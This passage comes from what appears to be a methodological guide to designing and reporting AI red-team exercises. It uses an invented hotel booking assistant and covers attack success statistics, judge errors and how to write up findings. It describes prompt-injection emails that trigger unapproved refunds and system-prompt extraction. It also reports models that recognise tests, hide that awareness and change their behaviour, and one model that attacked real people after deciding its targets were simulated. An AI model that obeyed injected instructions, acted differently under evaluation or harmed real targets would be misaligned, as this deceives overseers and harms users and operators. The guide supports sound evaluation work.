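Attackers, whether people or agents, work from instructions about what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much those instructions affect the results. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways instructions and their settings vary. These include length, how narrowly the instructions name a risk, whether they give examples, and whether they define harm.

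For their experiment, the researchers then rewrote each of five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacker model produced 100 attacks from each version and sent them to five target models. This made 22,500 attacks in all, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

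| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

More specific instructions steadily lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy. The average recovered at the most specific level entirely because of psychological harm. The researchers found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

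The researchers controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Length, examples and definitions came with the original instructions, and with only five sets of these, some other difference between them could explain the results. The result for definitions is also statistically the weakest of the four. This evidence is too weak to justify deleting a team's definitions of harm. A team that is worried about their effect can give the full definitions to the judge and a shorter brief to the attackers.

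Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm changes the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test. The comparison is rough, since it rests on three kinds of harm and five models. Some harms may also be easier to elicit regardless of how the instructions describe them.

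Their practical conclusion is more reliable than the exact ratio. Finding few harms in an area is evidence about the team's instructions as well as about the model. If the hotel chain tells its testers to "obtain an unauthorised refund", they may never test whether the assistant can be talked into cancelling a stranger's room. The report would then have no findings about cancellations because of the brief, and an auditor could discover this only by reading the brief.

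Feffer and colleagues therefore want teams to disclose their instructions. If the full text could help an attacker, they suggest describing it under the thirteen headings instead. For most applications, the results report can include the full instructions in an appendix, and the customer version can include the description. The disclosure should also cover instructions to AI agents, because a person wrote the first brief even if software did everything afterwards.

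### Mapping the attacks to public lists

Many reports label each attack with a category from a public list. OWASP publishes one top ten for LLM applications and another for agentic applications, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The OWASP lists mainly help a reader see what kind of weakness the team found, while ATLAS helps describe how the attacker exploited it. An attack that obtains a refund through a hostile email could be labelled using all three.

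The labels give readers a shared vocabulary. A customer with reports from two suppliers can see that "email hijacking" in one and "indirect injection" in the other are the same problem, and an engineer can use the label to look up published defences. The lists also help before the test, when the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends using OWASP's LLM list as a source of ideas for scenarios. Since the lists change, the report should give the edition it used.

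A supplier's table with every category ticked does not establish coverage, because a category can be ticked after one weak attack. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that even a large number of attacks may aim at only a few results, so a team can test many injected instructions and leave other harmful outcomes untested. For example, an assistant might resist every attempt to obtain a refund but send a guest a mostly correct booking summary with the wrong cancellation deadline.

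Automated tools can make the same mistake look more precise. *AutoRedClaw* measures coverage by counting combinations of risk category and attack strategy, and the count rises as the tool generates more attacks. This is a fair way to check that the attacks are varied, but the count covers only the tool's own categories, which won't include a risk specific to one hotel chain.

A more honest table shows what the team did in each category and what it didn't try. For the booking assistant, part of it might look like this:

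| OWASP category, 2026 list | Outcomes the team tried to cause | Outcomes or routes it did not try |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Refunds and disclosure of bookings, through email text and PDF files | Instructions in images; false information sent to guests |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Release of another guest's booking | Gradual collection of details over several weeks |
| Excessive agency | A refund on the wrong booking | Many small refunds that stay under the €200 limit |

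The right-hand column will never be complete, but the product owner can act on it. An obvious next test, for instance, would be many small refunds.

### When the model suspects a test

Red teaming relies on the application behaving in a test much as it would in real use. Recent models often detect signs of a test, such as invented data or inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and may change their behaviour.

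According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI published a comparison on 3 November 2026 of how six models behaved in a test and in real use. The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether the models respect warnings, then looked at similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

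The models' success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it tested resistance to prompt injection, presumably because they treated genuine warnings as an attacker's text. The match between test and real cases is approximate, and six models is a small sample.

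In this study the test made the models look worse than they were. A test of the booking assistant could easily make it look better than it is, because the model may recognise a hostile email as an injection test and refuse a refund that it would pay in normal use. The team can't assume in advance whether a test will overstate or understate the danger.

It is difficult to check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. One method is to search its reasoning for remarks about being tested, but *Propensity Inference* (2026) notes that evaluators often see only a summary of the reasoning or none at all. A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could identify evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.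 *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model mentions a test unprompted and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked.

Counting the remarks in which a model suspects a test does not measure how that suspicion affects its behaviour. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 for this omission. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

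A team testing an application can do a quick, partial check of whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The team can run the same attacks in two versions of the staging copy, one with obviously invented guests and one with realistic names, dates and correspondence. If the success rates differ clearly, the report should give both and treat the rate from the realistic version as the better guide. If they don't, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests.

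The methodology section should state how realistic the environment was, whether the testers could read the model's reasoning, how often the model mentioned being tested, and what comparison the testers made. If they checked none of this, one sentence saying so is enough.

A successful attack counts even if the model suspected a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI cybersecurity test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it believes the setting is simulated. If the booking assistant pays a stranger €200 while remarking that this is probably a test, the report should still include the payment as a finding.

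### A sample methodology statement for the booking assistant

The details are invented and follow on from the sample scope statement.

> The team developed 4 risk scenarios into 11 attack scenarios and 30 written procedures, and ran 28 of the procedures. The other two, which the scope lists as not tested, concerned card-number requests from a hijacked assistant and instructions planted in a booking record. The testers then added modified versions of 6 procedures and 8 new procedures, 3 of them based on ideas from an AI agent. They ran each of the resulting 42 procedures 20 times, resetting the staging copy before every attempt. An automated tool also sent 1,200 prepared prompts as emails, once each, and a tester checked every result that the tool marked as successful. The AI agent worked for six hours with a spending limit of €150 and could read the assistant's replies but not the system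 prompt. Appendix B gives the versions of the tool, prompt set and attacker model, and the agent's failed runs. The two testers spent 160 hours on the exercise, including 90 on manual attacks. One specialises in web security and the other in attacks on LLMs, and neither has worked in hotels. Their instructions (Appendix C) named refunds and guest records as targets and gave two examples of hostile emails, but did not mention cancellations or false information. The testers could not read the model's reasoning, but the assistant's replies mentioned a possible test in 9 of 840 attempts. The testers repeated 5 procedures with more realistic guest records and saw no clear difference, though 5 are too few to rule one out. Appendix D lists every procedure, including those that failed, with its risk scenario and its category in the 2026 OWASP list.

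## Methodology: how success was judged and counted

The testers of the booking assistant ran each of their 42 procedures 20 times, for a total of 840 attempts, but most readers will see only a few percentages. The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of counted attempts. The team decides which attempts to count and which of those were successful, so an auditor needs to know those decisions as well as the result.

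The exercise produced three main findings. The team ran three procedures for each attack scenario, and each row below covers one scenario. The last column is explained later.

| Finding | Successes | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1: an email triggers an unapproved refund | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8 to 26% |
| F-2: the assistant discloses another guest's booking | 2 of 60 | 3% | 1 to 11% |
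| F-3: the assistant reveals its system prompt | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68 to 88% |

### The decisions behind a percentage

For F-1, the team counted an attempt as successful only if the payment records showed a refund. It could also have counted attempts in which the assistant requested a refund and the payment service refused, which might have given a higher success rate from the same logs. Either rule is defensible if the team chose it in advance. F-2 needs a more detailed rule that covers partial disclosures, such as an arrival date without a room number.

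Researchers are often careless about how they judge attack success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They point out that a model can comply with a request without producing anything harmful. In one of their examples, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. A rule that only checks for refusals would count this as a successful attack.

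The report also needs a rule for which attempts count in the denominator. Palo Alto Networks calculates its rate only from attacks that get a valid response, which excludes requests that end in an error. Excluding an error is reasonable if a server crashed, because the attack never reached the application, but misleading if a filter blocked the attack, because that was a successful defence. If 12 of the 60 attempts behind F-1 had ended in errors, excluding them would have raised the rate from 15% to 19%. The report should therefore give the number of errors and their causes.

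The same product runs each prompt several times but counts at most one success per prompt. Suppose the three procedures behind F-1 succeeded 7, 2 and 0 times in 20 attempts each. Two of the three worked at least once, so the success rate is 67% per procedure, compared with 15% per attempt. Dropping the procedure that never worked would raise the per-attempt rate to 23% (9 of 40). A reader who sees only one of these three figures can't work out the others, though all come from the same logs.

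Attempts that a tester made while still adjusting the prompt's wording shouldn't count. Testers tend to stop adjusting when an attempt works, so the last few attempts will include a lucky success more often than they should. The team should settle the wording and then start counting from zero.

Some researchers count a request as broken if any of several tries succeeds, while *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers requiring all of them to succeed. At F-3's rate of 80%, at least one of three independent tries succeeds 99% of the time, but all three succeed only 51% of the time. The "any" rule better reflects the risk because an attacker usually needs only one success. The "all" rule helps an engineer who wants an attack reliable enough to demonstrate or use in a regression test.

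The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, can matter more than any of this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that searched for refusal phrases gave this method a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. For one of the three models, the researchers read the 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

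### How much 60 attempts can tell

If the testers ran the same 60 attempts again, they would probably not get exactly nine refunds. A confidence interval shows how much a measured rate could differ from the true rate because of this kind of chance. If the testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval works well for small counts. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

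( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

For F-1, p is 0.15 and n is 60. The middle of the interval is 0.171 and the distance to each end is 0.090, so the interval runs from about 8% to 26%. The middle is above p because the formula pulls extreme rates towards one half. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't do this, and for F-2 it gives an interval from −1% to 8%, which includes impossible negative success rates.

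Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many attempts. With 36 successes in 240 attempts, F-1 would have an interval of 11 to 20%. Whether to do another 180 runs depends on the decision. A product owner who would switch off refunds at 8% as readily as at 26% already knows enough. Choosing a likelihood level for the rating also requires other information, such as how many people would try the attack.

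The interval covers only chance variation between attempts. It doesn't account for errors by the judge, differences between the staging copy and the live system, or better attacks the team never thought of.

Better attacks can change an attack success rate far more than chance does. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, showed this in tests of agent hijacking, which is indirect prompt injection against an AI agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, to attack an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They developed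 the attacks on one random selection of tasks and measured them on others, so the increase doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the tasks they counted.

The model is now two years old, and its rates don't indicate how current models would perform. But any team that tries only published attacks could make the same mistake and report an 11% attack success rate for an application that a determined attacker would break most of the time.

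CAISI also recommends reporting a success rate for each malicious task alongside the average. Its five test tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. For the booking assistant, combining F-1, F-2 and F-3 would give 59 successes in 180 attempts, or 33%. Most of those successes only revealed the system prompt, so the hotel chain would learn almost nothing about refunds from the average.

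### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker whose email fails can send another. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At F-1's rate of 15%, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. The ends of F-1's interval, 8% and 26%, give roughly 57% and 95%.

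Even a very low success rate can be serious if tries are easy to repeat. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries. They also sent 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2 a hundred times each, without any jailbreak. The stricter of two judges found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, but had found none when the model answered each request once. Some responses were incoherent or off topic, so the true figure may be lower.

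The formula only works if every try has the same chance of success. CAISI repeated its five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had succeeded 57% of the time and the tries had been independent, the average would have risen to almost 100%. It reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder than others, and repeating an attack that hardly ever works raises its success rate only a little.

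The three F-1 procedures differ in the same way. To estimate the chance of at least one success in ten tries, the team can calculate how often ten attempts drawn at random from the 20 in the log would include a success. If c of n logged attempts succeeded, the estimate for k tries is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this method because putting an estimated per-attempt success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate.

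| F-1 procedure | Successes in 20 attempts | Estimated chance of at least one success in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | More than 99% |
| B | 2 | 76% |
| C | 0 | 0% |
| Average of the three | 3 | 59% |

An attacker who picks one of these emails at random and sends it ten times succeeds about 59% of the time, not 80%. An attacker who has procedure A is almost certain to get a refund. The report should therefore list the successes for each procedure and describe the 80% as an illustration of what a 15% chance means.

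The counting method needs at least as many logged attempts as the number of tries in question. To estimate success over more tries than it has logged, a team can use a model such as the one in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). The model assumes that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, which the team fits using a small number of attempts per request. Three procedures are far too few to fit this curve.

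### When attempts are not independent

Two attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances of the other. The testers of the booking assistant reset the staging copy before every attempt to keep the attempts independent. Without a reset, an earlier hostile email might stay in the assistant's memory and make later attacks less likely to succeed, or the assistant might read a false booking note left by an earlier attack. If the developer has set the model to always give the same answer to the same input, 20 runs of that input provide no more information than one.

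Attempts with the same wording also tend to succeed or fail together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are. With 20 attempts per procedure and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 60 attempts carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and F-1's interval would widen to roughly 5 to 36%. The split of 7, 2 and 0 successes suggests that ρ is nearer 0.2, but three procedures are too few to estimate it well.

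The original interval of 8 to 26% is fine for judging how often these three emails work. The owner is usually worried about similar emails that the team didn't write, and the wider, corrected interval is better for judging those.

Attempts by human testers and AI agents are also hard to count, because these testers learn from each reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last answer, has made only one trial. A second trial would need a new tester who knows nothing about the first. The report should therefore list the hundreds of messages that the booking assistant's AI agent sent over six hours as one campaign, and leave them out of any success rate.

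Kaur's example of a confusing unit comes from Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts but had generated five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

### When two rates can be compared

Readers will want to compare success rates between suppliers, products, or tests before and after a fix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for doing so. The rates must describe quantities that can sensibly be compared (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

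The paper's main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on the same Llama 2 model. One scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring jailbreak had 392 responses to each request and needed only one success, while the other had a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The paper also reports sending 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model up to 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its output turned up. This produced at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

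The number of responses each attack is allowed can change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues found that one jailbreak led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed it by 50 points when both were allowed the same number of responses. They had also simplified the first jailbreak's search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

Measurement can go wrong even when two tests have the same design. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a set of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but only one clearly did. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a system is dangerous. Judges may also make different mistakes on different products. In a worked example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the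 judge misses more successes on one system and counts more failures as successes on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

A supplier who reports 15% success per attempt and another who reports 80% within ten attempts may have found the same weakness, so the hotel chain should ask both for the counts per attempt. If it can't get them, it shouldn't rank the products.

The conditions apply only to comparisons, and the paper notes that many red-team exercises just look for examples of bad behaviour. One unapproved refund in the payment records proves that F-1 exists, however often it occurs.

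### How to check the judge

The safest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to check a record of what happened. A script can search the payment log for refunds and the assistant's replies for sentences from the system prompt, so F-1 and F-3 need little interpretation. For F-2, a person or a model has to read the replies and judge them, and the team has to find out how often those judgments are wrong.

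Two measures describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of real failures that it does not flag. Accuracy alone can hide serious problems when successes are rare. If 3% of attempts succeed, a judge that never flags anything is 97% accurate.

Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models to eight automated judges, and one of the researchers labelled them by hand. By the hand labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's, which is no clear difference. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge put the first model's rate at more than twice the second's, and another did the reverse. The rate also depended on the cutoff: when a judge scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, while counting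 only 5 gave 1.3%.

One person supplied all the labels, and the models are old, so these figures don't show which judge is best today. But the eight judges disagreed on only 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 that the person labeled as successes, so a team with little time should start with the responses on which two different judges disagree.

Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are right, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses, they did little better than chance. These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so the sample included few of the easy refusals that most judges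 get right.

The same paper shows that a method generating thousands of responses gives the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and a single false alarm counts as a success. On one model, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

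Judges also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges on 596 responses with human labels. A classifier built for the purpose found 97% of the successes, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three general language models used as judges found between 6% and 65%. Many teams check only the flagged responses, which would remove the false alarms but not find the missed successes.

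To measure both kinds of error, the team should have two people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged attempts under the written rule, without seeing the judge's verdicts. It should do this separately for each type of attack, since a judge that recognises disclosed bookings may be poor at recognising false cancellation deadlines. People also miss defects, as Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found in *Catching One in Five* when they had two people review 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. The reviewers disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those one reviewer had missed a real defect.

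When people overrule the judge, the report should keep both verdicts. Palo Alto Networks' product exports the original verdict, the correction, who made it and when.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true success rate from the flagged rate. The flagged attempts are a mixture of real successes that the judge caught and failures that it flagged by mistake:

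flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists developed for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 144 of 1,200 attempts, or 12%, and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true success rate is 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or about 8%, which means about 99 attempts succeeded. The judge caught 89 of them, missed 10, and wrongly flagged 55 failed attempts. False alarms outnumber misses because far more attempts failed than succeeded.

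The corrected rate is also uncertain, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are only estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the team measured the judge on 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the interval in this example runs from about 2% to 13%. Labelling 400 failures instead of 100 would narrow it to about 5% to 11%. When most attacks fail, extra human checking is most useful on failures.

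*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable with a poor judge, because its denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is then close to zero. If sensitivity is 0.55 and specificity is 0.50, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of 20 points in the result. In that case, the team should get a better judge or have people label a random sample and report the rate from that sample.

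The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing, because it then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues studied an automated check that decided whether new versions of the ordering agent could be released. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. A 95% interval for 0 of 100 has an upper limit of 3.7%, so the result would have looked reassuringly precise.

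Much of the fault lay in how the developers had connected the parts. The judge noted a possible bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the release check was based only on crashes and a few fixed rules, so the judge's notes had no effect on it. These were ordinary quality defects, not attacks, but a red team's software could fail in the same way. The team can test for this by running a few attacks known to have succeeded through the whole system.

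### What no successes can prove

Suppose the testers hid instructions in PDF attachments, using three procedures with 20 attempts each, and all 60 attempts failed. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 4.9%, 60 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, because 0.951^60 is about 0.05. The team can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 5%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. The Wilson formula gives 6% because it allows for error on both sides.

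This bound applies only to repeated use of those three procedures, under the same conditions and with the same judge. It is much weaker evidence about a new PDF attack. If the team treats each procedure as a single trial, it has 0 successes out of 3, which gives an upper bound of 63% no matter how many times each procedure is run. That figure also assumes the three were a random selection of possible attacks.

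Kaur tries to calculate how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The method compares a worrying success rate with an acceptable one, which Kaur usually sets at half the worrying rate. If a clean result is much more probable at the acceptable rate, it is good evidence of safety. For 60 independent attempts, the calculation gives these results:

| Worrying rate | Chance of 0 of 60 at that rate | Chance at half that rate | How much the result favours the lower rate |
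|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 1% | 55% | 74% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 97% | 1.03 to 1 |

Sixty clean attempts are therefore fairly good evidence against a weakness that works one time in twenty, but almost no evidence against one that works one time in a thousand. To favour the lower rate by 10 to 1, the team would need 458 attempts for a worrying rate of 1% and 4,602 for 0.1%. If the worrying rate is low enough, the number of attempts needed exceeds any budget, and Kaur concludes that the owner then needs another kind of evidence. For the hotel chain, this could be a payment service that refuses any refund without a staff member's approval.

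Kaur also argues that skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a campaign would break a weak application 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it fails, the odds that the application is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean attempts to match this if the worrying rate were 0.1%. A campaign that would break 85% of acceptable applications is far less informative, even if its success rate is high.

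The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are hard to get. Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrations. A team could estimate the higher figure by attacking a weakened copy of the booking assistant, such as one with its filters off. This is worth doing because if testers can't break the weakened copy, their failure to break the real one shows very little. To estimate the lower figure, the team would need an application that everyone agrees is acceptable, and few companies have one.

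Halving a worrying success rate may still leave it too high. If a hostile email succeeds 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, an attacker who sends 200 of them still has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. A company can compare the two rates to learn whether a new version is better than the old one, but an owner deciding whether to release it should start from the number of attempts an attacker can make.

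Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But both results point towards safety in this example, because a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower. With this many prompts, a single failure points towards danger and is still outweighed by a clean result only if the worrying rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur also accepts that one reproduced failure proves the model can do harm, which no number of clean results can disprove. For a refund weakness, the owner usually needs that proof.

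The most serious limit, which Kaur acknowledges, is that a clean result on one set of attacks puts no upper bound on the success of different attacks. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% is a practical example. The report should therefore never shorten "0 of 60 with these three procedures" to "resistant to PDF attacks".

### A sample statement on judging and counting

The details are invented and follow on from the sample methodology statement.

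The team set these rules before the first attack. A refund attack succeeds if the payment log shows a refund that no member of staff approved. A disclosure attack succeeds if the assistant gives the attacker any detail of another guest's booking, or confirms that the booking exists. A system-prompt attack succeeds if a reply contains at least one full sentence of the prompt, in the original or in translation. Scripts judged refund and system-prompt attacks. The two testers judged disclosure attacks independently, disagreed on 3 of 60, and asked the security department to decide those. The counts exclude attempts made while a tester was still changing the wording. None of the 180 attempts behind F-1, F-2 and F-3 ended in an error. F-1 succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts, with 7, 2 and 0 successes out of 20 for its three procedures. The 95% intervals are Wilson intervals and apply only to these procedures;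 results for similar emails could vary more widely. Three procedures that hid instructions in PDF files had no successes in 60 attempts. This gives them an upper 95% bound of about 5%, but is weak evidence about other PDF attacks. A language model judged the 1,200 automated prompts. The testers checked everything it flagged, read 200 randomly chosen replies it had not flagged, and found one missed success among those 200.

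## Findings: what each entry must contain

A finding describes one weakness, with its evidence, consequence and rating. The example below is the full entry for F-1, the refund weakness in the booking assistant. It describes the attack only in general terms so the owner can share it with people who don't need the attack text. The details are invented and continue the earlier sample statements.

| Field | Entry |
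|---|---|
| Identifier | F-1, version 1, 19 October 2026 |
| Title | A stranger's email can trigger a refund that no member of staff has approved |
| Affected component | Booking assistant 2.3: email reader and refund tool |
| Attacker and access needed | Anyone who can email the hotel chain; no account or password. The testers had read the system prompt, which may have helped them. |
| Preconditions | The email gets past the spam filter, which the testers bypassed. The attacker knows the reference number of a booking. The refund is €200 or less. |
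| Steps | The attacker hides instructions inside an ordinary complaint. The assistant follows them and requests a refund, and the payment service pays it. The exact emails are in the restricted appendix, as procedures A, B and C. |
| Evidence | Full records of all 60 attempts, in the restricted appendix. Successful attempts: A02, A05, A06, A11, A14, A17, A19, B08 and B15. |
| Count of successes | 9 of 60, or 15% (95% interval 8 to 26%). A: 7 of 20; B: 2 of 20; C: 0 of 20. |
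| Consequence shown | An outsider could order refunds on other people's bookings. The dummy payment service recorded nine, of €80 to €200 each. No real money moved. |
| Consequence inferred | The live system would lose up to €200 per successful email. Refunds go to the card that paid for the booking, so an attacker who wanted the money would need a booking of their own. The testers did not try this, or several refunds on one booking. |
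| Whether the operator noticed | No alert appeared, and nobody on duty reported a refund. The tests ran in office hours, and the security department knew the dates. The finance department does not see dummy payments, so its checks remain untested. |
| Cause | Confirmed in the design documents: the refund tool checks the amount, but not whether the hotel owes the guest a refund. Probable: the model treats text in an email as instructions. |
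| Rating | The owner adds severity and likelihood in the final report. |
| Proposed fix | A member of staff approves every refund. |
| Owner | Product owner of the booking assistant |
| Status | Open on 19 October 2026. The lead tester told the product owner on 7 October, after the first success. |

### Who needs each field

Few people will read the whole entry, but each field has a reader who would make a mistake without it.

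| Field | Reader | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Auditor | Can't tell whether a retest concerns the same weakness |
| Title | Executive | Doesn't see what could happen to the company |
| Affected component | Engineer | Looks for the fault in the model when it is in the refund tool |
| Attacker and access needed | Risk officer | Can't judge how many people could try the attack |
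| Preconditions | Product owner | Can't check whether the live product meets them |
| Steps | Engineer | Can't repeat the attack |
| Evidence | Auditor | Has to take the testers' word for it |
| Count of successes | Engineer | Mistakes one lucky retest for a fix |
| Consequence shown | Executive | Can't separate what happened from what the testers fear |
| Consequence inferred | Risk officer | Sees only dummy payments and concludes that nothing is at stake |
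| Whether the operator noticed | Risk officer | Counts on an alarm that never went off |
| Cause | Engineer | Blocks the wording of one email and leaves the refund tool unchanged |
| Rating | Executive | Doesn't know which finding to deal with first |
| Proposed fix | Product owner | Can't work out what the fix would cost or delay |
| Owner | Risk officer | Has nobody to ask about an overdue fix |
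| Status | Customer | Can't tell whether the weakness is still there |

"Not tested" and "not known" are acceptable entries. Busy writers may be tempted to fill gaps in a long form by copying, which probably happened in the Japanese sample final report. It gives the same description of current defences for all three weaknesses, a basic prompt filter that encoded text might get round. That is relevant to prompt injection, but not to how confidential documents get into the store. The sample also has no field for whether anyone noticed the attacks or who will carry out each fix.

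### An odd output, a weakness and a harm

If the booking assistant answers a complaint with half a line of nonsense, that is an odd output, and it may never happen again. If an email can make the assistant drop its usual format and print whatever the sender chooses, the testers have found a weakness, because an attacker could build on it. They have demonstrated a harm only when something the hotel chain wants to prevent happens in the test, such as a refund appearing in the payment log.

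In the sample, the Japan AI Safety Institute labels six of the seven procedures "success" and the seventh "possible success". One of the six revealed a weakness by making the chatbot print a harmless phrase. Two others, with the same label, searched the store for confidential documents, which comes much closer to a real leak.

According to a note in the sample, the team did not always prove that an attack worked, because it aimed to find weaknesses, and signs of weaknesses, that the company could fix. This is a reasonable use of limited time, since a company can add a defence without waiting for proof. But the note doesn't identify which procedures it applies to, so a reader has to doubt all six successes.

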